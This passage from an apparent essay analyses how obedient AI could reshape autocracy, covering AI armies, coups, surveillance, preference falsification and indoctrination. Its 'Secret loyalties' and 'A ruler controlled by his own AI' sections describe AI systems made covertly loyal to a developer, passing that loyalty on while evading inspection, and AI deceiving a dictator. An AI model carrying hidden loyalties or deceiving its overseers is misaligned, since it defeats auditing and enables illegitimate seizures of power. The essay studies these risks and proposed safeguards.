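Obedient AI would have had a different effect in each city. If Ceaușescu's army had consisted of AI loyal to him, it would have kept shooting, and he would probably have survived that week. By most accounts the Shah was unwilling to order a massacre, so AI loyal to him might never have been ordered to carry one out. In Moscow, AI loyal to Gorbachev personally would have stopped the plot, while AI that obeyed the defence minister would have stormed the parliament. AI loyal to the presidency would have had to find out whether Gorbachev was too ill to govern, as the plotters claimed. If he was, the Soviet constitution gave his powers to the vice-president, who was one of the plotters.

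### An army loyal to one person

Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could free rulers from this dependence on other people. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too. Robots that could fully replace soldiers might instead obey a single person. They wouldn't have to replace the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough for some coups when the plotters could stop other units from intervening.

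A country could end up with such an army without anyone planning a coup. Military rivalry would push governments to automate quickly, and a war scare would reduce scrutiny. The head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so he has a respectable reason to ask that the robots obey him. Today's military AI is designed only to follow instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping it within the law. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, a popular president replaces officials with AI that puts his directives first and barely checks their legality. Some officials resign in protest. Resignations used to deprive a ruler of people he needed, but this president already wanted to automate their posts.

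With an army of obedient AI, a ruler could have as many loyal soldiers as he could afford to build, and he could let them be competent. Asad could not get this from the Alawites. The general in McMahon and Slantchev's model weighs his ambitions against his privileges, but an obedient AI general would have no ambitions. Any ruler who completed the change to such an army could have the kind of control over his allies that Stalin gained only through years of purges.

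The transition to robots would be dangerous for the ruler, though, because human officers would still command most of the troops and could see that they would soon lose the power to restrain him. On Svolik's account of why allies rebel, this is a strong reason to strike early. A careful ruler might automate his own guard first, or wait for a long war, when coups seem to be less likely.

An AI army that obeyed only the ruler would do less to preserve his doctrine than to keep him in power. The Moscow plotters of 1991 acted against Gorbachev largely because he was giving up things they believed in. A ruler with such an army could abandon his doctrine without fearing a plot like theirs.

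### Who could still defect

Even an AI army depends on some people, at least at first. Engineers maintain and update it, someone holds the credentials that authorise commands, and other people make its chips and run the power stations.

Each engineer would have much more power than a soldier. A soldier who deserts takes one rifle, but an engineer who can alter the software might be able to disable the whole army or turn it on the ruler. The ruler could pay two hundred engineers better, and watch them far more closely, than he could two hundred thousand soldiers. He could also make a coup harder by dividing up the engineers' access and requiring several people to approve each change. Like keeping a second army, this would have a drawback, because repairs and updates would take longer, which could matter in a war.

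Credentials raise a similar problem. If the ruler alone holds them, anyone who steals them or forces him to use them controls the army. If he shares them with ministers, he depends on his ministers again.

Suppliers have limited power because withholding supplies works slowly. Stănculescu's order took effect within hours, but a foreign company that stops selling chips doesn't disable the ones a regime already has, so it might take years to weaken the army. Workers at a power station could act faster, but the army could have its own generators, and AI might eventually run the power station as well. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate, and that this could fall below $1 once factories make them in large numbers. Until then, a regime would still need many people to keep its machines working, but few of them could act quickly enough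 to stop an order to shoot.

The engineers' position might not last either. Davidson and colleagues expect AI eventually to do most of the work of developing AI. The ruler would then depend on very few people, perhaps only those who set the values of the AI systems that develop the others.

### Secret loyalties

Davidson and colleagues describe how the head of an AI company could make a government's army secretly loyal to him. He first replaces his employees with AI systems that openly obey him. He then orders those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes that loyalty on to the next one it designs. Several generations later, the government buys military AI from the company. The army may inspect it thoroughly, but by then the systems that designed it have had a chance to hide the loyalty.

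Human conspirators have to recruit one another. If each of 30 plotters has an independent 5% chance of giving the plot away, the plot has about a 21% chance of staying secret. Coup-proofing works largely by increasing the number of people a plot needs. Copies of an AI that are secretly loyal to a plotter remove this protection, because few people need to know about the tampering that made them loyal, and no copy will get nervous and confess.

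The tampering wouldn't have to affect the whole army. In the AXRP interview, Davidson suggests that secret loyalty in 10% of the systems might be enough if the other 90% were built to do nothing during a constitutional crisis.

Secret loyalties may be hard to build into AI. In 2025, Davidson and colleagues wrote that developers could already train AI to deceive people about its intentions, but that the deception was basic and easy to discover. Better AI will help auditors as well as plotters. But if one company has much stronger AI than anyone else, it may be the only one able to check its own products properly. Davidson and colleagues recommend giving auditors access to the training data and the model's internals, and using systems from several independent companies in military AI.

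A ruler who bought AI from several companies would probably do so for the same reason that Asad kept several security agencies. If one company developed all his AI, he would depend on that company for protection, and it would have the same power to remove him that an army has always had.

An army of AI copies could also defect more suddenly than a human army. The Shah's army disintegrated over months, which gave his government some warning and time to respond. An AI army with a secret loyalty would pass every inspection and obey every order until all its copies changed sides at once.

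### A ruler controlled by his own AI

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that autocrats should also fear the AI itself. To take over a democracy, AI would have to deal with a legislature, courts, the press and many other centres of power. In an autocracy, it might only have to manipulate one suspicious person. Harari compares this to the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control what information reached him. In his modern version, a security system wakes a dictator in the night with a warning that his defence minister is about to kill him and a request for permission to kill the minister first. The dictator has no way to check the warning, and if he always believes the system, it effectively rules the country.

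This requires either AI with aims of its own or a person who has secretly taken control of it. Obedient AI would not deceive the dictator on purpose, though it could be mistaken, or less obedient than its builders intended. The dictator would not be able to tell these cases apart.

When the emperor Tiberius became suspicious of Sejanus, the commander of his guard, he secretly gave the command to another officer, Macro, and had Sejanus executed in 31 CE. A ruler with a second, independent AI system might do something similar if he came to distrust the first. If every adviser and guard is a copy of the same system, he has no independent one to turn to.

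### AI designed to refuse

The Alpha officers were able to refuse orders without anyone designing them to. Whether an AI follows a ruler's orders in every circumstance or refuses some of them depends on how its developers train it.

Anthropic has tried to design AI that would refuse to help with a seizure of power. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic notes that people who grab power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, and asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands". It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells Claude to refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic. It also asks Claude to judge whether a use of power is legitimate by considering whether the process is fair, whether anyone can hold the people in power to account, and whether they act openly.

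O'Keefe and his co-authors, who proposed law-following AI in 2025, rely on the law instead. They call AI agents that would break the law for the people they serve "AI henchmen", and they are especially worried about governments using them. Davidson and colleagues also want AI to follow the law, but think it should refuse to help insert secret loyalties into AI systems even where that is legal. They suggest that no one person should be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders might need approval from several senior officials, and perhaps judges could veto them.

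Law-following AI might have accepted Ceaușescu's orders once he had declared a state of emergency by decree. AI that applied Anthropic's broader test might refuse such orders, but it would have to make political judgements that many governments won't want it to make. Its refusals would also depend on who controls its training. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude can refuse to take part in something but should not resist being retrained or shut down through legitimate channels. Ceaușescu had no way to retrain Stănculescu, but a ruler who gained control of an AI's training could still remove its refusals.

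Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. They still think the safeguards would help, because many people who might seize power would do so only if an easy opportunity arose. A government also can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own, and removing other safeguards would antagonise powerful people who benefit from them.

The designers would also have to decide what AI should do after it refuses. If it stands aside, as the Iranian commanders did, a small force with fewer scruples can win, which is how Davidson's 10% would succeed. If it fights to defend the constitution, it has to decide who is attacking the constitution, and in Moscow both sides claimed to be defending it.

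## Popular revolt and what rulers cannot find out

Soldiers have to choose between a ruler and a crowd only once a crowd has formed, and rulers are bad at predicting when that will happen. In September 1977 the CIA studied Iran and judged the Shah's position very secure. He fled 16 months later. As Kuran documented in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the Shah's enemies hadn't expected his fall either. Ayatollah Khomeini kept announcing that the monarchy was about to collapse, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would survive. That December Khomeini's lieutenants were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired the following April.

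Lenin also failed to foresee how soon revolution would come to Russia. In early 1917 he told a Swiss audience that older men like himself would not live to see it, but the tsar fell weeks later.

### Why people hide what they think

Kuran, an economist, argues that people who dislike a government tend to hide it as long as the opposition looks weak. He calls this preference falsification. In his model, a person gains or suffers for the side he takes in public, and the gain from taking a side grows with the number of people already on it. He also pays a psychological price for pretending. In simplified form, he sides openly with the opposition when

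*F*(*S*) + *d* > *f*(1 − *S*)

Here *S* is the share of the public that he expects to support the opposition, *F*(*S*) is his gain from joining it, *f*(1 − *S*) is his gain from staying with the government, and *d* is how much he values no longer pretending. If *S* rises a little, the people who most hate pretending switch sides. That raises *S* again, and people with a smaller *d* follow. Afterwards everyone can talk about the grievances they used to hide, so historians find plenty of causes and the revolution looks inevitable.

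His hopes for the country affect his choice only through *d*, because one person has almost no influence on whether a revolution succeeds. Caplan (2007), in *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, remarks that a man who wants Stalin dead may still be wise to serve as his bodyguard. Caplan uses this point against the economist Ludwig von Mises, who thought that no dictator could defy public opinion for long. In 1927, Mises cited Lenin's retreat on farming as an example. A year later Stalin began forcing the peasants into collective farms, which most of them hated, and by 1933 private farming had almost disappeared. The collective farms lasted about as long as the Soviet Union, so a doctrine can stay in force for sixty years without ever being popular.

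Kuran's historical evidence shows that people were surprised, but it doesn't quite show that they had been hiding their views. Some Iranians may have changed their minds during 1978. Surveys provide more direct evidence. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) found that more than 90% of respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly. Other respondents were asked only how many statements on a list they agreed with, so nobody could tell which ones. Measured this way, support was between 50% and 70%. That is still a majority, but the party has far more hidden opponents than open ones.

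### Ten people in a square

Even a ruler who knew how many people opposed him might not be able to predict a revolt. Suppose there are ten people in a square. One will protest even if nobody else does, the next will join once one person is protesting, the next once two are, and so on up to the last, who is waiting for nine. The first person starts, the second joins him, and soon all ten are protesting. Now suppose only the second person were different, and waited for two others instead of one. The first person would protest alone, even though the average number of others they wait for would have risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

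Granovetter introduced this example, with a crowd of 100, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He pointed out that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

Large crowds are probably less fragile than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, ran simulations in which people occasionally act out of character, joining too early or failing to join when they normally would. In one set, groups had 100 people, who on average would join once 25 others had. When everyone stuck to their threshold, only about a quarter of the groups mobilised. With an average error rate of about 3%, all of them eventually did, because someone always joined early when the crowd would otherwise have stalled. Groups of ten stayed unpredictable.

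If this is right, when most people are close to joining, arresting the first person in the square only delays the revolt. But Macy and Evtushenko's simulated protesters can go home at any time. In a police state, someone who joins on impulse may be in prison the next morning, which will make his neighbours more careful. Real gaps in people's willingness to join are therefore likely to be harder to bridge than simulated ones, and real revolts harder to predict.

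### Leipzig in autumn 1989

East Germany had seen almost no mass protest since Soviet tanks crushed a workers' revolt in June 1953. On 4 September 1989 around 1,200 people gathered at St Nicholas' Church in Leipzig with banners calling for an open country, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* (the SED was the ruling party). Three weeks later about 5,000 marched on the city's ring road. Museum in der Runden Ecke's *September 25, 1989* reports that the police were too surprised to intervene. The following Monday up to 20,000 people protested, according to the museum's *October 2, 1989*.

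The decisive march came on 9 October. In *The Triumph of Nonviolence in Leipzig*, Schneider (1990) recalled 70,000 "fearful yet unyielding" demonstrators facing massive security forces, whose local leaders chose restraint. The Los Angeles Times (1989) put the crowd at 50,000 and reported that the march a week later was the country's biggest protest since 1953. *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig (October 23, 1989)*, from German History in Documents and Images, gives an estimate of 250,000 marchers for 23 October. Estimates for 6 November range from just over 300,000 to half a million, the figure in the museum's *November 6, 1989*. The Berlin Wall opened three days later, and East Germany ceased to exist within a year.

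The crowd grew much as a threshold model would predict. Susanne Lohmann's *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), a study of 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991, argues that the marches revealed how bad the regime was, as well as how many people opposed it. Each citizen knew only part of the truth, and learned from a large turnout that others had had similar experiences. Lohmann thought the marches faded because they had less and less left to reveal. But the marchers had also won most of what they wanted, which could explain the decline on its own.

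The turnout also fits a simpler explanation. When the police held back on 9 October, marching became safer for everybody, whatever the size of the crowd. Tens of thousands of people had also left the country through Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia that summer, so discontent was already becoming hard to hide. Safety in numbers probably mattered most in the first weeks, when nobody knew what the police would do.

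### What subordinates tell a ruler

On 31 August 1989, four days before the Leipzig demonstrations began, Erich Mielke, head of the East German secret police (the Stasi), asked his regional chiefs whether an uprising like the one in 1953 was about to break out. One of them replied that it wouldn't, because they were there to prevent it.

The more people fear a ruler, the less willing they are to tell him anything he might not like, so he can't tell real supporters from frightened ones. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). During China's Great Leap Forward of 1958 to 1962, local officials reported record harvests to please their superiors. The state then collected grain as if those harvests were real, and millions starved. But fear doesn't silence everyone. In September 1989, the Stasi reported in writing that even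 party members were disillusioned, and the leadership did little with the reports.

A ruler who chooses advisers for loyalty can also end up with worse ones. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models a dictator who doesn't know whether she is vulnerable and relies on a subordinate to find out. If he warns her, she can choose a policy that is safe but has drawbacks. If he prefers the opposition and sees that she is vulnerable, he can tell her that she is safe and let her fall.

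Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the ruler is vulnerable in one year out of five. A loyal adviser who is right 90% of the time would miss the danger in 2% of years, and a loyal one who is right 60% of the time would miss it in 8%. But if the better adviser would betray her half of the times he saw a real weakness, she would fall in 11% of years. The worse adviser is safer for her because he is too unsure of her weakness to risk treason. He also raises many false alarms, which lead her to adopt wasteful policies. A ruler who could expect a quiet retirement might accept some risk of betrayal to avoid this waste. One who has jailed or killed her opponents can expect the same if she loses power, so she chooses the loyal but less competent adviser. Egorov and Sonin conclude that repression and bad decisions reinforce each other, and that a perfectly rational dictator can end up in an information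 bubble.

Egorov and Sonin offer suggestive evidence from Russia. Putin gave high posts to several former bodyguards and, by many accounts, ignored military and foreign-policy experts before invading Ukraine in 2022. Egorov and Sonin admit that most of this evidence is anecdotal, and that someone can find a justification for every disastrous decision they list. McMahon and Slantchev's alternative, giving a capable general fewer resources, would let a ruler avoid part of the trade-off between loyalty and competence. Franco appointed competent economic reformers in the late 1950s, but Egorov and Sonin note that he had become much less repressive by then.

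Obedient AI would remove this trade-off for advisers, as it would for generals. An AI adviser would also have no career to lose by reporting bad news, though the ruler could still retrain it until he liked its answers.

The AI would also have to obey the ruler rather than his local officials. In 2022 a corruption scandal caused a run on rural banks in the Chinese province of Henan. Local officials reportedly turned depositors' pandemic health codes red to stop them from travelling to protest. If AI systems in a provincial office obey the governor, they will help him hide a scandal from the central government more efficiently than his clerks could. If they obey the central government, the governor can hide much less, although he can still influence the information they receive.

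### What surveillance has achieved so far

The best evidence that surveillance AI reduces unrest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) compared reports of local unrest with records of government purchases. Local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology after protests in their area. To estimate whether the technology reduced unrest, the paper used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest. Weather that favours protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less.

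That test is clever because officials don't control the weather. But places that buy cameras may also hire more police, and censorship can affect which protests get reported. The result probably still shows that a determined local government can reduce ordinary protests, even if facial recognition is only partly responsible.

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, are more sceptical. Any system that estimates how dangerous people are needs a cut-off above which the police treat someone as a threat. If the cut-off is low, the police harass many innocent people, who resent it, and if it is high, they miss real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian think China's government swings between the two. Local officials enforced pandemic controls rigidly for almost three years, until protesters in several cities held up blank sheets of paper in November 2022. The government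 dropped most of the controls within weeks, but it also detained some of the protesters.

They also cite Iran, where the government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code. Many women kept breaking it, and in January 2026 millions of people joined the largest protests since 1979. The regime survived by shooting protesters, possibly more than thirty thousand of them, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian.

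These cases show that surveillance can fail, but not how often, because the protests it prevents leave no record. They are also compatible with Beraja's findings, since cameras may discourage a hundred villagers with a land dispute but do much less to deter protests over a grievance that the whole country shares.

### Five thousand plotters among fifty million people

Serious opponents are hard to find because they are rare. Suppose 5,000 people in a country of 50 million are plotting against the government, and an AI detector correctly classifies 99% of plotters and 99% of everyone else. It flags 4,950 plotters but also about 500,000 people who aren't plotting, so only about one in a hundred of the people it flags is a plotter.

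Anastasopoulos and Lian use the same ratio, one threat in ten thousand people, but go too far in concluding that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic. A more accurate detector changes it a great deal.

| Accuracy for both groups | Plotters found | Innocent people flagged | Share of the list who are plotters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 4,950 | 500,000 | 1% |
| 99.9% | 4,995 | 50,000 | 9% |
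| 99.99% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| 99.999% | 5,000 | 500 | 91% |

A regime could also have a second system investigate everyone the 99% detector flags. If the second system is also right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent of the first's, 4,900 plotters and 5,000 innocent people would remain flagged. AI could do this cheaply, whereas human analysts would have a long backlog. But two systems trained on the same police files will tend to flag the same harmless eccentrics. If the second system repeated half of the first one's false alarms, 250,000 innocent people would remain flagged.

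A regime with enough police could get through even the long queue. The Stasi had about 91,000 employees for 16 million people. At that ratio, a country of 50 million would have roughly 280,000 officers, who could spend ten working days on each name and finish the first list in under a month.

Some rulers wouldn't bother to investigate suspects. Stalin's police arrested about 1.5 million people in 1937 and 1938, close to 1% of the Soviet population. Most were innocent of any plot, but his regime survived. False alarms are a problem for a government that cares about public anger or needs the people it arrests, so the low base rate of plotters limits careful repression more than terror.

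Human review often provides less protection than it seems to. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examines six AI systems, including China's policing platform IJOP and Russia's Sfera, and finds that weak compliance by operators can make human oversight meaningless in democracies as well as autocracies.

Rulers may also be unable to predict more accurately what the people who matter most in a revolt will do. A plotter's plan leaves traces, but most of the people who marched in Leipzig in November had no such plan in August. Whether a person joins depends on how many others do, so even a perfect record of his life so far may not reveal what he will do next month.

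### Whether AI can learn what people hide

A ruler can measure discontent without identifying each discontented person, and the rarity of plotters doesn't affect the estimate. Suppose a system misjudges 10% of loyal people as discontented and 10% of discontented people as loyal. If it classifies 42% of the population as discontented, the ruler can work out from these error rates that the true figure is 40%.

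But the ruler has to know how often the system is wrong, and to measure that he needs a sample of people whose real opinions he already knows. If his training data come from people who were pretending, the system learns to classify good pretenders as loyal. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that autocrats who rely on machine learning may become more deluded, because censored speech and officials' self-serving reports return to them as apparently objective analysis. Yang and Roberts (2021) found one sign of this when they trained simple language models on two Chinese encyclopedias. The model trained on Baidu's censored encyclopedia associated democracy with more negative words than the model trained on Chinese Wikipedia.

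That experiment concerns what a model learns about words, but a state can also observe what people search for, whom they call, how they spend money and what they say in private chats. Few people can keep up a pretence in all of these at once. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) expects AI to improve how autocrats process information, which used to be one of their main weaknesses. Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that people adapt by using coded language or leaving their phones at home, so the system is always learning from outdated behaviour. An obedient AI that could listen to nearly every conversation would make such evasion much harder.

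Even with AI, rulers would probably miss some of what people think, and how much they miss depends on whether people still have any private life to observe. A state that destroys privacy may learn a lot at first, but once people know that it hears everything, they have a reason to pretend at home too, and the new data become less reliable. The Chinese list survey worked because respondents believed that nobody could trace their answers. If a ruler boasts that his AI sees everything, people lose that belief and such a survey no longer works.

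### Safety in numbers

A ruler who can't predict who will join a protest can still punish those who do. Granovetter assumed that the risk of arrest falls as a riot grows. If the police can make 1,000 arrests in a night, a person's chance of arrest is 50% in a crowd of 2,000 and 1.4% in a crowd of 70,000, so each new marcher makes it easier for the next one to join.

If cameras identify nine marchers out of ten whatever the size of the crowd, and AI officials block their bank accounts the next morning, joining late is almost as dangerous as joining first. One brave person may then never set off a chain of others joining. The difficulty of predicting rare events doesn't arise here, because everyone in the square is a suspect. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is much better at identifying people in such situations than at predicting who will become a threat.

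Masks help marchers a little. Marchers may also expect to win before they are punished, as they could in Leipzig, where the police held back. They could count on this far less often if obedient AI also controlled the weapons. Still, a city of half a million can't function if the state cuts off 300,000 of its people, at least while the state needs them to work.

### When the state no longer needs people's work

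Iran's oil workers went on strike in the autumn of 1978 and within weeks had cut production to a fraction of its normal level. Although the Shah's soldiers could shoot demonstrators, they couldn't run the oil industry. In Poland, strikes in August 1980 forced the government to accept an independent trade union, Solidarity, which soon had about ten million members. The army suppressed it in December 1981, which ended the strikes but didn't make people work well. After new strikes in 1988, the government agreed to negotiate.

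Workers can also limit what a regime does without overthrowing it. Kopstein's *Workers' resistance and the demise of East Germany* criticises accounts of 1989 that give intellectuals the leading role. The 1953 revolt had begun as a strike against higher work quotas, which the government withdrew before the tanks arrived. Until the regime fell, its leaders remained wary of demanding more from workers.

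Von Knebel argues that dependence of this kind helped create modern democracy. Rulers who needed mass armies, taxes and educated workers gave people the vote in return, and most European countries introduced universal suffrage around major wars. He doubts that fear of revolution was the main reason, but he deliberately focused on transitions that rulers started or helped along, which makes revolution look less important than it was. Rulers may also have feared revolt because they needed the rebels' labour, so the two explanations overlap.

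Advanced AI could end rulers' dependence on workers. If people do all the work, a strike by half of them cuts output by about half. If AI does 90% of the work, the same strike cuts output by only about 5%. In the early stages, though, the jobs still done by people might be ones that everything else depends on, so a few thousand strikers could stop the whole economy. They would lose that power once AI could do those jobs too.

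Refusing to pay taxes would become just as ineffective against a state that owned the machines. Oil states offer a rough comparison. Von Knebel notes that the Gulf states stayed authoritarian as they grew rich, and he attributes this to oil wealth being unable to move abroad to escape a democratic majority's taxes. Another common explanation is that rulers with oil revenue don't have to bargain with taxpayers. But Iran, also an oil state, still needed its oil workers in 1978. If private companies owned the AI instead, the state would need their taxes, and bargaining power would pass from millions of workers to a few owners.

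Obedient AI would protect doctrines as well as rulers. Lenin gave up the planned distribution of goods in 1921 because his government couldn't survive without the peasants' grain and the sailors' loyalty. If machines had grown the grain and crewed the ships, he would have had little reason to change the policy, even if the peasants and sailors had hated it just as much.

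## New generations and the loss of belief

A doctrine can lose its believers without a revolt, because believers grow old and their replacements start out with no particular beliefs. Suppose officials work from the age of 25 to 65, with equal numbers at every age. After 20 years half the staff is new, and after 40 years all of it is. So 40 years after a founder's death, no official has worked for him, and his convictions survive only if older staff taught them to younger staff. Forethought counts this replacement of generations as one reason views in democracies keep changing.

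Founding generations are also unusual because they chose the cause, often when it was dangerous to do so, while their children were born into it. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that 80% of believers' children come to believe, and that 10% of unbelievers' children convert. If all the founders believe, so will 80% of their children, 66% of their grandchildren and 56% of their great-grandchildren. The share eventually settles at *b* / (1 − *a* + *b*), where *a* is the share of believers' children who believe and *b* is the share of unbelievers' children who convert. In this example, that is a third. If the conversion rate stayed at 10%, believers would have to pass on their belief to nearly 99% of their children to keep 90% of the population believing.

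### The Half-Way Covenant

The Puritans who settled New England in the 1630s wanted churches made up only of people whom God had chosen to save. Most churches in Massachusetts soon required applicants for full membership to describe how they had experienced God's grace. Members could have their infants baptised, on the expectation that the children would have the same experience when they grew up. Many never did, and by the 1650s they had children of their own. It was unclear whether the churches could baptise these grandchildren.

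In 1662 a synod in Boston recommended a compromise later called the Half-Way Covenant. It let people baptised as infants have their own children baptised if they accepted the church's doctrine and discipline and lived decently. They still couldn't take communion or vote in church affairs without a conversion. Many congregations refused the compromise for years, and Boston's First Church split over it. In Northampton, the minister Solomon Stoddard later went further and gave communion to the unconverted. His grandson Jonathan Edwards tried to bring back the stricter rule, and the congregation dismissed him in 1750.

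The historian Edmund Morgan argued in *Visible Saints* (1963) that many of the second generation were so scrupulous that they doubted whether their own religious experiences were good enough. In his view, their faith had not faded, though it looks as if it had. If he was right, the founders had passed on their doctrine quite well, but they couldn't pass on the experience of conversion, which according to that doctrine only God could give.

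A church in this position must either keep the test and shrink or relax it and change what membership means. The choice was also political in Massachusetts, where until 1664 only full church members could vote for the colony's government.

### Late Soviet ritual

The Soviet Communist Party never had to relax its entrance requirements in this way, because it accepted people who only went through the motions. The anthropologist Alexei Yurchak, who grew up in Leningrad, described how this worked in *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More* (2006). Stalin could publicly correct anyone's Marxism. After he died, nobody had the same authority to judge new wording, so officials protected themselves by reusing old wording. Speeches and newspaper editorials became so standardised that a local secretary of the Komsomol, the party's youth league, could write his speech by adapting his predecessor's.

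People at Komsomol meetings read books under the table and raised their hands when the chairman asked who was in favour. Their votes showed their good standing as ordinary members more than their views on the resolution. This left them free to do things they cared about, including some the party also claimed to value, such as education and helping others.

Yurchak's account differs from Kuran's, in which people who dislike a government pretend to support it. Yurchak thinks many of the people he studied were neither believers nor secret opponents, and rarely thought about the literal meaning of what they were voting for. He relied on interviews and on diaries and letters from the time, largely from educated young people in cities, so it is hard to know how widely this applied. Both accounts help explain why hardly any of the party's around 15 million members resisted when Yeltsin suspended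 its activities in Russia in August 1991.

The empty rituals lasted for more than thirty years and ended because Gorbachev changed the doctrine from above. Widespread indifference evidently didn't bring down the regime on its own.

### How well indoctrination works

Some attempts to teach a doctrine to the young have had large and lasting effects. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006 of about 5,300 Germans in 264 towns and cities. They classed people as committed anti-Semites if they chose one of the two most hostile of seven possible answers to each of three questions, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world. About 10% of people born in the 1930s were committed anti-Semites by this measure, compared with just under 4% of everyone else. The people born in the 1930s were between 6 and 15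 years old when the Nazi regime fell, and they answered the questions more than fifty years later.

Indoctrination worked best where anti-Semitic parties had already been popular between 1890 and 1912. The number of radios, cinema seats or Nazi party members in a town made no measurable difference. Voigtländer and Voth conclude that schools and youth organisations were probably more effective than broadcast propaganda. Their inference is reasonable but indirect, because almost every German child went through Nazi schooling, so there is no untaught group for comparison. Children born in the 1930s also lived through bombing, defeat and occupation. Those experiences might have made them more hostile to Jews, but would not easily explain why this happened mainly in places that had voted for anti-Semites before 1914.

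The effect also seems to have persisted in later generations. In towns where the 1930s generation was especially anti-Semitic, people born after 1945, and even those born after 1975, were also more anti-Semitic than the town's old voting record would predict. Still, by this measure, about nine in ten of the people who grew up under intense Nazi racial indoctrination did not end up as committed anti-Semites.

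China provides a cleaner test of a much smaller change. Between 2004 and 2010 the government introduced a new high school politics curriculum, in different provinces in different years. Only incoming classes received it, so students one year apart at the same school could have different textbooks. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University and compared adjacent year groups from the same province, allowing for differences between year groups in other provinces.

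The new curriculum made students trust officials more, see China as more democratic and become more sceptical of free markets. These shifts were about 10 to 20% of a standard deviation. If attitudes follow a bell curve, that would move an average student from the 50th percentile to between the 54th and the 58th. Trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general didn't change, so the textbooks hadn't simply made students more trusting. The government also wanted students to have a more inclusive idea of Chinese identity and to give more support to protecting the environment. Their idea of Chinese identity didn't become significantly more inclusive, and their support for protecting the environment fell slightly if it changed at all.

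Cantoni and colleagues compared two textbooks by the same party, so they measured only what rewriting one subject adds to the political education students already receive. The effect of the whole education could be much larger. The revision had an effect even though the students were among China's best, knew that the party had political reasons for what it taught, and could find other views online.

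Communist East Germany had forty years to teach its doctrine. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, treated the division of Germany as an experiment, because the Allies drew the border without regard to what Germans on either side believed. In 1997, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than comparable West Germans to want the state to provide financial security for people such as the unemployed, the sick and the old. About a quarter of this gap existed because the East was poorer and gained from redistribution.

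By 2002 the gap had narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points. At that rate it would disappear between 20 and 40 years after reunification. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that about two thirds of the narrowing came from people changing their minds and one third from older people dying and younger ones growing up. The narrowing later slowed. In 2017 East Germans were still about 10 points more likely than West Germans to want the state to provide for the sick, and their children born after reunification also leaned towards state provision.

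Grigore Pop-Eleches and Joshua Tucker extended the comparison to the rest of the former communist world in *Communism's Shadow* (2017). They found that people in these countries were less supportive of democracy and markets than people elsewhere, and more supportive of state welfare. The longer people had lived under communism, the closer their views were to the official ones, except on gender equality. Years lived under communism as an adult had the strongest effect, which suggests that people learned much of this outside school. For example, someone who had a guaranteed job for thirty years may have come to expect one without studying communist doctrine.

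The same people could reject the regime that had taught them. In East Germany's only free election, in March 1990, the renamed ruling party won 16% of the vote. Schooling can shift opinions enough to matter in an election, and the shift can last for decades, especially when the teaching agrees with what parents already think or what people see around them. None of these studies shows that schools can reliably pass on a whole doctrine or a willingness to make sacrifices for it.

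Schools and social pressure may be better at weakening a rival doctrine than at instilling an official one. In 1950 more than nine in ten East Germans belonged to a church, and by 1989 about three in ten did. But Poland's communists ruled for roughly as long, and the Catholic Church there remained strong enough to shelter the opposition.

### Officials who need no conversion

A regime that has designed one good AI official can keep copying it instead of winning over each new generation of officials, as long as the values carry over when a new AI model replaces an old one. A party with such officials could fill every post without taking on less dedicated recruits. Its staff's beliefs would then stop changing with each generation, but the human population would still turn over completely within about a century, and so would the people who control the AI, unless they stop ageing.

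If the AI is loyal to a person or an office, its controllers' heirs matter far more than anyone else's children. A ruling family can educate its few children much more intensively than a state can educate millions. But with so few children, disappointments don't average out. Stalin's daughter Svetlana, for example, grew up in the Kremlin but defected to the United States in 1967.

Suppose each heir has an 80% chance of sharing the doctrine of the previous generation. With one ruler per generation, the chance that ten in a row believe it is about 11%. With five rulers who decide by majority, the chance that believers hold the majority in all ten generations is about 55%. This assumes that each heir forms beliefs independently and that the believers in one generation bring up the next. Heirs who grow up in the same palace would influence one another, so the benefit of having five would be smaller.

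### AI tutors and persuasion

A regime could use AI to make its heirs and citizens more likely to believe in its ideology. An AI tutor can respond to each child's particular doubts, for every child in the country at once.

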